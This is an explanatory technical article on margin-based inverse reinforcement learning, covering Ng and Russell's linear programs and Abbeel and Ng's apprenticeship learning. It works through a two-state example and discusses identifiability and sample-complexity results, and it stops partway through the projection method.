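# Margin-based inverse reinforcement learning: fitting a reward by comparing actions, policies and feature expectations

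## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a margin is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function (a numerical score for each situation, which the agent tries to accumulate) from a record of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Many different rewards can explain the same record, so an IRL method needs a rule for choosing among them. Margin-based methods, among the earliest in the field, either choose a reward under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by as much as possible, or adjust the reward until the behaviour it produces is close to the observed behaviour.

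Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented an early and influential set of algorithms for it. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations, and working out what reward a natural system is optimising. Any reward that leads to good behaviour is enough for the first use, but a biologist studying an animal needs to find the reward the animal is optimising.

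Inferring a reward from demonstrations is useful because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify how to weigh these goals, whereas demonstrating driving is easy. Replaying the demonstrator's exact path would not work, because the traffic is different each time. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, add that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effect of each action, can make a learned policy useless while the reward behind it still applies.

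Inverse optimization applies the same idea outside machine learning. Its methods take decisions as input and look for an objective that makes them optimal. For instance, they can estimate how travellers value different routes from the routes they take. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) review the field in *Inverse Optimization* and treat IRL as its branch for large sequential problems, in which each decision affects the situation the agent faces next.

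### The forward problem

Most work on IRL models the expert, the agent whose behaviour the learner observes, as acting in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ below 1, and a reward R. The next state depends only on the present state and action. In the classical inverse problem, the learner knows everything except R. It infers R from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions, or, in the most favourable case, from the expert's complete policy.

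A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(π) is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less. The action value Q(s,a) is the same kind of sum for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the value of following π from s′. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

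Many margin methods also assume that the reward is linear in known features. A vector φ(s) describes state s by a list of numbers (in driving, whether the car has just hit another, whether it is in the middle lane), and unknown weights w turn that description into a reward, R(s) = w·φ(s). Features can describe state-action pairs instead, with no change to the algebra. Writing sₜ for the state at step t, the value of a policy then becomes

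V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)]

= w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the vector of expected discounted sums of each feature. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so a learner can compute them once and score the policy under any candidate weights with a single dot product.

When the expert's policy is unknown, the learner estimates μ by averaging the discounted feature sums of the recorded trajectories. Recordings must end, but discounting limits the resulting error. Abbeel and Ng cut each trajectory after log(ε(1−γ))/log γ steps, which adds an error of at most ε when features lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, eight steps are enough.

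Occupancy frequencies describe behaviour in more detail than feature expectations. The frequency ρ(s,a) is how often a policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. Summing the features of all state-action pairs, weighted by ρ(s,a), gives the feature expectations μ, and summing the rewards in the same way gives the policy's value. The frequencies sum to 1/(1−γ) for every policy.

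### A two-state example

A process with two states is small enough to solve by hand. The states are s1 and s2, and the actions "go to s1" and "go to s2" are available in both states and always succeed. The agent starts in s1, γ is 0.5, and the features indicate the current state, so φ(s1) = (1, 0) and φ(s2) = (0, 1). The weights (w1, w2) are then the rewards of the two states. The expert, called the steady expert from here on, always goes to s2.

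| Policy | States visited | Sum for s1 | Sum for s2 | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to s2 (steady expert) | s1, s2, s2, s2, … | 1 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 | (1, 1) |
| Always go to s1 | s1, s1, s1, s1, … | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Alternate | s1, s2, s1, s2, … | 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 | 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 | (4/3, 2/3) |

Each row sums to 2, which is 1/(1−γ). A fourth deterministic policy keeps the agent in its current state, but from s1 it produces the same path as always going to s1.

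The weights w = (0, 1) reward only time spent in s2. The steady expert's value is then 0·1 + 1·1 = 1, while alternating has value 2/3 and always going to s1 has value 0. Following the expert's policy has value 1 from s1 and 2 from s2. In s1, the action value of going to s2 is therefore 0 + 0.5·2 = 1, and that of going to s1 is 0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5. In s2, the action values are 2 for staying there and 1.5 for going to s1.

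A mixture policy draws one of several policies at the start of an episode and follows it throughout, so its feature expectations are the weighted average of theirs. An agent that follows the steady expert's policy with probability 2/3, and otherwise always goes to s1, has μ = 2/3·(1, 1) + 1/3·(2, 0) = (4/3, 2/3). The alternating policy has the same μ, although it leaves s2 at once and the mixture never leaves s2 after arriving there. The two have different occupancy frequencies, but any reward on these two features gives them the same value.

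### Many rewards for one behaviour

The steady expert's lead over always going to s1 is w·(1, 1) − w·(2, 0) = w2 − w1, and its lead over alternating is a third of that. The expert is therefore optimal exactly when w2 ≥ w1, which holds for half of all weight vectors. Chan and colleagues call the set of parameters that make an observed decision optimal the inverse-feasible set. Finding this set is only the first step in solving the inverse problem.

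The set includes the zero reward. If both states have reward 0, every policy has value 0, so every policy is optimal, including the steady expert's. Every policy is also optimal under (7, 7). Such rewards are degenerate because they fit the demonstration only in the way they would fit nearly any demonstration. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this problem, and Ng and Russell named degeneracy as a key issue in all the cases they treated.

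Even with degenerate rewards excluded, behaviour does not determine the units of the reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, which preserves the order of the policies. Adding a constant to every state's reward also preserves the order, as long as no policy can end the process early. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as two ways of writing the same incentives, and treats this part of the ambiguity as trivial. In the two-state example, this is the only remaining ambiguity, since every pair with w2 > w1 is a rescaled and shifted copy of (0, 1).

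In larger problems, rewards that explain the same demonstration can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the process had a third state, s3, which the agent could also reach in one step and which the expert never visits. The expert would still be optimal for any s3 reward up to that of s2, so (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, −5) both explain the demonstration. But if something blocked the way to s2, an agent with the first reward would go to s3 and an agent with the second would stay in s1.

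Rewards can also move between steps without affecting behaviour. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the states. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. In the two-state example with w = (0, 1), setting Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 2 gives a new reward of 1 for moving from s1 to s2, −1 for moving back, and 0 for staying in either state. The agent is now rewarded for arriving in s2 rather than for being there, but the steady expert is still worth 1 and alternating is still worth 2/3. No weights on the two state features can express this new reward, so the choice of features rules it out by assumption.

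Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the whole family of changes that preserve optimal policies. A new reward R₂ belongs to it if some function Ψ of the states satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ then serves as the optimal value function of the new reward. How much of this freedom does harm depends on the purpose: as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out, someone who only wants an optimal policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

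### The margin as a rule for choosing

Margin-based methods take their name from a rule used in classification. Suppose a sheet of paper has a set of black points and a set of white points, with a clear space between them. Many straight lines separate the two sets. A support vector machine picks the line in the middle of the widest empty strip between them. The width of that strip is the margin, and it depends only on the few points at the strip's edges, which Cortes and Vapnik called support vectors. They defined the optimal hyperplane, the equivalent of the line in any number of dimensions, as the linear decision function with the largest margin between the two classes.

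The classifier gives a point x the score w·x + b, which is positive for black points and negative for white ones. Scores alone cannot measure the gap, because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the line. One fix is to scale w and b together until the nearest points on either side score exactly +1 and −1. The strip then has width 2/‖w‖, so the widest strip is the one with the shortest w.

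In IRL, the points are feature expectations and w is the reward. The learner looks for weights that put the greatest distance between the expert's μ and those of other policies. This rules out degenerate rewards such as zero, under which the expert has no lead. Under w = (0, 10), the steady expert's lead over always going to s1 is ten times its lead under (0, 1), although only the scale of the reward has changed, so a learner has to limit the size of the weights or fix the required lead in advance. The limit on w also decides between rewards that give equal leads, such as (0, 1) and (5, 6), since the lead in the example depends only on w2 − w1.

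An ordinary classifier is given its points as data, but in IRL the alternatives are all the other policies, and there are very many of them. The example has only four deterministic policies, but the 128-by-128 grid with four actions that Abbeel and Ng used in their experiments has 4^16,384, a number with nearly ten thousand digits. Much of the ingenuity in designing IRL algorithms has gone into avoiding having to list every policy.

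The other difference is that a wide margin has more theoretical support in classification, where Cortes and Vapnik bounded the expected error on new points by the expected share of training points that are support vectors. No comparable result guarantees that an expert's true reward rates the alternatives far below the expert's choice. A driver who finds two routes almost equally good still takes one of them. Ng and Russell presented their rule as a natural heuristic, and Arora and Doshi note that maximum-margin methods introduce a bias into the reward they learn.

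### Two meanings of "margin", and what the methods compare

The literature uses "margin" for two quantities. One is the expert's lead, the amount by which the expert's action or policy outscores an alternative under the fitted reward. This lead should be large, and it is what "margin" means below. The other is the distance between the expert's observed behaviour and the learner's, which should be small. A clearer name for this distance is "matching gap". In the example, a learner that always goes to s1 has a matching gap of √2, about 1.41, the straight-line distance from (2, 0) to (1, 1). A learner that alternates has a gap a third as large.

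The two are closely related, which may be why both are called margins. For a learner with fixed feature expectations, the largest lead the expert can have under any weight vector of length at most 1 equals the distance between their feature expectations. The weights that achieve it point from the learner's μ to the expert's. The result extends to sets of points. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* explains that finding the maximum margin between two separable sets is equivalent to finding the closest points of their convex hulls, where a set's convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains it. The convex hull of several policies' feature expectations is exactly the set of feature expectations that mixtures of those policies can reach. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between changing the reward to enlarge the expert's lead and finding a better policy to reduce it.

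Arora and Doshi divide IRL methods by their core approach into margin optimisation, entropy optimisation, Bayesian inference, classification and regression. Within margin optimisation they sort the methods by the quantities they compare:

| Compared | Quantity | Aim | Two-state example with w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | Q of the expert's action minus Q of the next-best action, summed over states | Enlarge | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
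| Feature expectations | Distance between the expert's μ and the learner's | Shrink | 0 for a learner that plans optimally |
| Action distributions | Difference between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities in each state | Shrink | 0.38 in each state for a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 |

A Boltzmann policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible. Suppose one of two actions has a value 0.5 higher than the other. With β = 1, the policy chooses the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62, while the steady expert always chooses it. With β = 10, the probability rises to 0.993. Because these probabilities change smoothly, a learner can measure the effect of a small change in the weights, whereas an optimal policy stays the same until it suddenly switches.

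Ng and Russell's linear programs compare action values. Arora and Doshi's survey puts maximum margin planning in the same group, although that method compares the value of a whole demonstrated trajectory with the best value any other trajectory can reach. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms compare feature expectations, as does a later version by Syed and colleagues that recasts the problem as a game against an adversary who picks the reward. Neu and Szepesvári's method compares action distributions. The survey lists structured classification, which Klein and colleagues introduced in 2012, under classification, but the method scores actions by w·μ and fits w with a large-margin classifier, so it also depends on the expert's lead over other actions.

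## Ng and Russell's linear programs (2000): a margin over actions

An expert is optimal when, in every state, no available action has a higher action value than the one the expert takes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* writes this condition as linear inequalities on the reward. A linear program, which maximises a linear objective under linear constraints, then selects among the rewards that satisfy them. The paper has three versions of the program: one for a small set of states, one for a state space too large to list, and one for a learner that has only recorded trajectories. In the first two, the learner has the expert's whole policy.

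### When a policy is optimal

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the inequalities from the Bellman equations, which tie the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Write the rewards as a vector R with one entry per state. Let Pₑ be the matrix whose row for state s holds the probability of each next state when the expert acts in s, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for another action a. The values of following the expert's policy then satisfy

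V = R + γPₑV, so V = (I − γPₑ)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s.

An agent that takes a once and then returns to the expert's policy gets R + γPₐV, while the expert gets R + γPₑV. R and γ are common to both, so the expert's action is at least as good exactly when PₑV ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives

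(Pₑ − Pₐ)(I − γPₑ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The expert's policy is optimal if and only if the reward satisfies this condition. If all the inequalities are strict, it is the only optimal policy.

Each inequality concerns a single departure from the expert's policy. This is enough because if no single departure helps in any state, no sequence of departures helps either. A learner therefore needs one inequality for each alternative action in each state. On the 128-by-128 grid mentioned earlier, that makes 49,152 inequalities, which a computer can handle.

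In the two-state example, states s1 and s2 have rewards r1 and r2. The steady expert always goes to s2, so V(s2) = 2·r2 and V(s1) = r1 + r2. From either state, going to s2 leads to V(s2) and going to s1 leads to V(s1), so the condition is 2·r2 − (r1 + r2) ≥ 0, or r2 ≥ r1.

### The program and its terms

For a finite set of states and a known policy, the program is to maximise

Σ min [(Pₑ(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γPₑ)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁,

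where the sum runs over the states s, the minimum runs over the actions other than the expert's, and Pₐ(s) is the row of Pₐ for state s. R has to satisfy the optimality condition, and no reward may exceed R_max in absolute value. The minimum is not itself linear, but a standard device removes it: the learner adds one variable per state, requires it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and maximises the sum of these variables.

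The first term adds up, over all states, the expert's lead over the next-best action. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, says its purpose is to penalize any single-step deviation from the expert's policy. The term omits the factor γ that appears in a true difference of action values. In the example, the sum for the weights (0, 1) is therefore 2, although the action values differ by only 0.5 in each state. Including γ would only change the scale of λ.

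The bound R_max keeps the learner from increasing the objective without limit by scaling up the reward. Zhu and colleagues point out that the size of R_max does not affect which states receive a non-zero reward, and a user can set it to any positive number.

The last term subtracts λ times the L1 norm of R, which is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. Ng and Russell considered small rewards concentrated in few states to be simpler. Unlike a penalty on squared rewards, an L1 penalty tends to set many entries to exactly zero. But if λ is too large, every entry becomes zero, which brings back the degenerate reward that the first term was meant to exclude. Fischer describes a threshold at which this happens and recommends setting λ just below it, because that gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

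In the two-state example with rewards between −1 and 1, the objective is

2(r2 − r1) − λ(|r1| + |r2|).

For a given total size |r1| + |r2|, the first part of the objective is largest when r1 ≤ 0 ≤ r2, where it equals twice the total. The objective then becomes (2 − λ)(|r1| + |r2|). If λ is below 2, this is largest when both rewards are as far from zero as the bounds allow, so the solution is (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, the solution is (0, 0). If λ is exactly 2, every reward with r1 ≤ 0 ≤ r2 scores zero, and all of them are optimal.

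Two states are too few for the penalty to produce a sparse reward. The effect appears once the process has the third state from the previous section, s3, which the expert never visits and which the agent can reach in one step from anywhere. The next-best action then leads to whichever of s1 and s3 has the higher reward, and the objective is

3(r2 − max(r1, r3)) − λ(|r1| + |r2| + |r3|).

| λ | Answer with two states | Answer with three states |
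|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Between 1.5 and 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Between 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Above 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

To widen the expert's lead by lowering the other rewards, the learner has to lower r1 and r3 together, which incurs the penalty twice. Above λ = 1.5, the wider lead no longer makes up for the penalty, so only s2 keeps a nonzero reward. A λ just below the threshold of 3 therefore gives the reward most people would guess.

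Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the threshold. If the summed lead has a gradient at R = 0, as it does with two states, the threshold is the largest absolute entry of that gradient, which is 2 here. If the minimum creates a kink at R = 0, as it does with three states, there are several candidate gradients, and the threshold is the smallest of their largest absolute entries. In practice, they find the threshold by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval of λ values according to whether the program returns zero.

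### Why large gaps are only a heuristic

The optimality condition does not favour a large lead. An expert whose true rewards are (0.9, 1) always goes to s2, as does one whose true rewards are (−1, 1), and the program gives (−1, 1) for both. In the three-state process, it assigns s3 a reward of −1 or 0 depending on λ, although the demonstration shows only that s3 is no better than s2. The sum also gives every state equal weight, however rarely the expert visits it.

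The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) notes that Ng and Russell thought other useful heuristics might exist. The Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise presents the margin as a secondary objective, added because the optimality condition has many solutions, and says that studies have chosen different objectives to suit their applications.

### Large state spaces

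When the state is a car's position and speed, for instance, a learner can neither store a reward for every state nor write down every inequality. The second version of the program assumes a reward that is linear in known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The expert's value function is then linear in the same weights:

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + … + w_dV_d(s),

where V₁ is the value the expert's policy would have if the first feature were the whole reward, and so on for all d features. The learner computes or approximates these d functions once. After that, the expected value of the next state under any action is a linear function of w.

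Infinitely many states still give infinitely many constraints, so the learner samples a large but finite set of states and compares actions only there. The features may also be too crude for any reward other than zero to make the expert optimal, so the program allows w to violate the constraints but penalizes violations. Each state contributes p(x) to the objective, where x is the expert's lead over the next-best action, p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0. For example, a reward that puts the expert ahead by 3 in one state and behind by 1 in another scores 3 − 2 = 1.

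Since p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, the problem remains a linear program. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, which fixes the scale. Fischer reports that Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically. A larger factor would bring the program closer to the original constraints, while a factor of 1 would let a lead in one state cancel an equal deficit in another. With any of these factors, the expert may no longer be optimal under the returned reward.

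### Learning from trajectories alone

The third version drops the assumption that the learner knows the expert's policy. It needs recorded trajectories, a simulator of the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find an optimal policy for any reward. It compares whole policies by their value from the starting state, because the learner can no longer compare actions in states where it has no record of the expert.

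The learner begins with one randomly chosen policy and then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the feature expectations of the expert from the recordings, and those of every policy found so far from simulated trajectories.
2. Choose weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the sum of p(expert's value − other policy's value) over the policies found so far.
3. Find an optimal policy for the new reward and add it to the list.

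The learner stops when the reward is satisfactory, or, in The Gradient's account, after a large number of rounds.

Suppose the first policy in the two-state example always goes to s1. Its feature expectations are (2, 0) and the expert's are (1, 1), so the learner maximises p(w2 − w1) and obtains w = (−1, 1). The optimal policy for this reward is the expert's own, so the search ends after one round. In larger problems, each new policy exposes another flaw in the current reward, but each round also requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. A lecture at Brown University (2024) describes the algorithm as not very practical or efficient but an important first step. Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program over feature expectations (2004) keeps the same loop, while structured classification (2012) learns action margins without repeated planning.

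### The tests of 2000

Ng and Russell tested the programs on three small simulated tasks. The GitHub user Shaz-5 restates and reimplements the set-ups in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

An agent starts in the lower-left square of a 5×5 grid and travels to the upper-right square, where it stays. It can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The learner receives the policy and the transition probabilities. In the results that The Gradient reproduces from the original paper, the recovered rewards become simpler as λ rises, and the true reward is non-zero in only one square. When Shaz-5 repeated the test with a trained agent's policy, the recovered reward was close to the true one.

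The mountain-car task tested the version for large state spaces. A car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it does. The state is the car's position and velocity, but the fitted reward used only position, represented by 26 Gaussian features, each a smooth bump centred on a different position. The fitted reward captured the structure of the true one.

The trajectory version ran on a continuous version of the grid, where the state is a point in the unit square. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 where both coordinates are at least 0.8 and 0 everywhere else, and the agent can leave the rewarded region. With two-dimensional Gaussian features, the algorithm produced solutions that Shaz-5 calls reasonable.

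These results show that the programs work on problems of this kind, but the problems suited them. An L1 penalty favours rewards that are nonzero in only a few states, and the grid's true reward is nonzero in just one. The grid test also gave the programs the exact transition probabilities.

### When the learner has to estimate the transitions

A learner that estimates Pₑ and Pₐ from data solves the program for a slightly wrong environment. The reward it finds makes the expert optimal in that environment, but perhaps not in the real one. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) criticised earlier methods for offering no guarantee against this.

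The program is vulnerable to estimation errors because it maximises the sum of the leads and requires each one only to be zero or more. Its solution can have a lead of 0 in one state if that allows a lead of 5 in another. If the estimates are slightly off, the true lead in the first state may be −0.01, which would mean the expert's policy is no longer optimal.

Komanduru and Honorio describe the optimality condition geometrically. For each state and alternative action, they form the vector F = (Pₑ(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γPₑ)⁻¹, so that F·R is the expert's lead. A reward R explains the expert if all these vectors lie on the side of the plane through the origin that R points toward, or on the plane itself, where the plane is at right angles to R. In a separable problem, some reward puts them all strictly on that side, which makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. In a borderline problem, every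 reward that explains the expert leaves at least one vector on the plane, and the smallest estimation error can push it across. In some other problems, only constant rewards explain the expert. Komanduru and Honorio say that no non-zero reward does so in these problems, which is too strong because a constant reward explains every policy.

Their method applies to separable problems. It minimises ‖R‖₁ subject to F·R ≥ 1 for every state and every alternative action, using the estimated vectors F. This is an L1-norm support vector machine that allows no violations and separates the vectors F from the origin. The constraint no longer allows a lead of zero, so it excludes the zero reward without any λ to tune. In the two-state example every F is (−1, 1), so the method minimises |r1| + |r2| subject to r2 − r1 ≥ 1. Both (0, 1) and (−1, 0) are solutions, as is every weighted average of the two, so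 minimising the norm does not always give a unique reward.

How accurate the estimates must be depends on β, the largest number for which some reward with ‖R‖₁ = 1 gives the expert a lead of at least β everywhere. In the example, β is 1. Suppose that no entry of any estimated F is off by more than ε. A reward with true leads of at least β then has estimated leads of at least β − ε, and dividing it by β − ε satisfies the constraints. The method's own answer R̂ has the smallest norm of all the rewards that do, so ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε). Its true leads are at least

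1 − ε‖R̂‖₁ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε),

which is zero or more as long as ε ≤ β/2.

To reach this accuracy with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ)

samples, where n is the number of states, k the number of actions, and α the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. The requirement grows roughly as n² log(nk)/β². In a borderline problem β is 0, and no finite number of samples is enough.

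Komanduru and Honorio compared the two programs on 30 randomly generated MDPs with five states and five actions, and on another 30 with seven of each. Both programs received the same estimated transitions, and a trial counted as a success if the resulting reward made the expert optimal under the true transitions. The support vector method reached 100% success shortly after the number of samples the theory prescribes, while Ng and Russell's program was still far behind. Komanduru and Honorio do not report the λ they used for Ng and Russell's program, which makes the size of the difference hard to interpret. However, a zero reward would have counted as a success, so the failures must have come from non-zero rewards that made some other action better than the expert's.

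The guarantee requires a very large number of samples. In the five-state test, β was about 0.0032. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.2 (the highest α possible with five states), the formula gives about 700 million samples. Even without the constants, n² log(nk)/β² is about 8 million. The tests also used γ = 0.1, so rewards more than a step or two away hardly mattered. With γ = 0.9 and the same β, the bound would be about 70,000 times larger.

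The learner also needs to know where the actions that the expert avoids would lead, so more expert demonstrations would not supply these samples. The tests used data from trajectories with random actions. Separability is also a restriction. In the final square of Ng and Russell's grid, every action leaves the agent where it is, so F is zero there and no reward can give the expert a positive lead. A learner would have to leave that square out of the constraints.

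A user who does not know β can still check an answer. The sample size gives a limit on ε that probably holds, and if ε‖R̂‖₁ is well below 1, the reward very likely makes the expert optimal in the real environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) found, in 160 trials per sample size, that β strongly affected how much data a related algorithm needed. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructed families of separable problems to derive a minimum number of samples.

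### Experts who change their goals

The original program also requires the expert to pursue one goal throughout. If an expert in the two-state example alternates between s1 and s2, its lead is ⅔(r2 − r1) in s1 and ⅔(r1 − r2) in s2, and both can be non-negative only if r1 = r2. Both leads are then zero, so with any positive λ the program returns (0, 0). It would also return zero reward everywhere for an animal that runs back and forth between food and water.

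Zhu and colleagues wanted to make the program usable in neuroscience and psychology, where further analyses may depend on the recovered reward and other researchers need to reproduce it. Many IRL methods search for a local optimum, so their answer can depend on where the search starts. Ng and Russell's program is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Zhu and colleagues rewrote it in about 30 lines of code using CVXPY, a Python library that accepts optimisation problems in nearly mathematical notation.

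To handle changing goals, they cut the expert's trajectory into segments and fit a separate reward to each. The optimality condition then applies only to the states visited in that segment, with transition matrices reduced to those states. If an action would certainly lead outside them, the reduced model leaves the agent in place. If only some of the outcomes lie outside, they scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The expert can therefore go left through a square in one segment and right in another without contradiction. However, each segment's reward covers only the states visited in it and is fitted in a simplified copy of the environment.

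Their first test used the full policy on a 16×16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. The program took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 means the vectors point in the same direction), and the optimal actions under the two rewards agreed in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, so the other 6% are probably ties, where another action is equally good under the recovered reward. Komanduru and Honorio's constraint forbids such ties, in which the expert's action has a lead of zero.

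In the second test, a simulated snake on a 48×48 grid chased a reward that moved to a random square each time the snake reached it. The trajectory had 2,022 actions, and the reward moved 48 times. The program located the reward correctly in every segment, its predicted actions matched 94% of the snake's, and solving all the segments took 432 milliseconds. However, Zhu and colleagues gave the program the times at which the reward moved, so each segment ended when the snake reached its target, and choosing the last square of each segment would also have located the reward. With a real animal, a researcher would first have to infer the switching times. Zhu and colleagues suggest using change-point detection or a model with hidden goals to do this.

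## Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning (2004): a margin over feature expectations

Ng and Russell's trajectory version builds up a list of policies and looks for a reward under which the expert does better than all of them. Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but changed its goal. Their learner needs a policy that earns about as much as the expert's under the expert's reward, whatever that reward is, and does not have to recover the reward itself. It finds such a policy by bringing its own feature expectations μ close to the expert's.

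### Why matching μ is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the true reward is w*·φ(s). The absolute values of the weights w* sum to at most 1, so no reward is larger than 1 in size. Write μₑ for the expert's feature expectations. The values of a learner's policy π and the expert's policy then differ by

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μₑ| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μₑ‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μₑ‖₂.

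The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second step holds because the length of w* is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A learner with a matching gap of at most ε therefore comes within ε of the expert's value under every reward of this form, so it doesn't have to identify the true one.

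In the two-state example, a learner that alternates has a gap of about 0.47 from the steady expert, but under the weights (0, 1) it earns only 0.33 less.

The argument does not require an optimal expert. But the bound applies in both directions, so a learner that matches a mediocre driver will drive about as badly. Syed and Schapire's game formulation later addressed this limit. If the features miss part of the true reward, the learner can lose an additional amount proportional to the largest error in any state. Rescaling one feature also changes which policies count as close, a sensitivity that Neu and Szepesvári later tried to remove.

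### The max-margin algorithm

The learner needs the features, an estimate of μₑ from recordings, and a way to find an optimal policy for any reward it proposes. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that give the largest t for which w·μₑ ≥ w·μⱼ + t holds for every policy j found so far.
3. Stop if t ≤ ε.
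4. Otherwise, find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Ng and Russell maximised a sum of leads, so a large lead over one policy could make up for a small lead over another. In Abbeel and Ng's method, t is the expert's smallest lead, so the learner can raise it only by choosing weights that widen the lead over the policy that comes closest to the expert. Ng and Russell also limited each weight separately, which kept their problem linear. Abbeel and Ng limit the length of w instead, which makes step 2 a quadratic program.

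This quadratic program is the support vector machine problem, with μₑ on one side of the margin and the feature expectations of the listed policies on the other. Any support vector machine solver can therefore carry out step 2.

### The margin is a distance

For fixed weights, the expert's smallest lead over the listed policies is also its smallest lead over all their mixtures, because the value of a mixture is an average of theirs. The learner can therefore replace the list by the convex hull H of its feature expectations. The minimax theorem then allows it to swap the order of the two optimisations:

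t = max over w of min over μ in H of w·(μₑ − μ)

= min over μ in H of max over w of w·(μₑ − μ)

= min over μ in H of ‖μₑ − μ‖₂.

For a fixed μ, the expert's largest lead is the distance from μₑ to μ, as in the first section, which gives the last line.

The largest margin is therefore the distance from μₑ to the hull, and the best weights point from the closest mixture towards the expert. A learner that maximises the margin also finds this mixture. Step 4 then looks for the policy whose feature expectations go furthest in the direction of those weights. Adding a policy cannot shrink the hull, so t never rises from one round to the next.

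When the loop stops, the learner has a list of policies. For any reward with weights of length at most 1, some policy on the list earns at least the expert's value minus ε, but which policy that is depends on the reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest having a person examine the policies and choose one. With k features, the person needs to examine at most k + 1 policies, because any point in the hull is a mixture of at most k + 1 of the listed policies. They also suggest that the learner could instead compute the closest point in the hull and follow the corresponding mixture policy, which has a matching gap of at most ε.

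### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program. The learner keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at μ₀, and uses w = μₑ − μ̄ as its weights. After finding an optimal policy for these weights, with feature expectations μᵢ, it moves μ̄ along the line towards μᵢ, to the point closest to μₑ:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μᵢ − μ̄), where α = (μᵢ − μ̄)·(μₑ − μ̄) / ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖₂².

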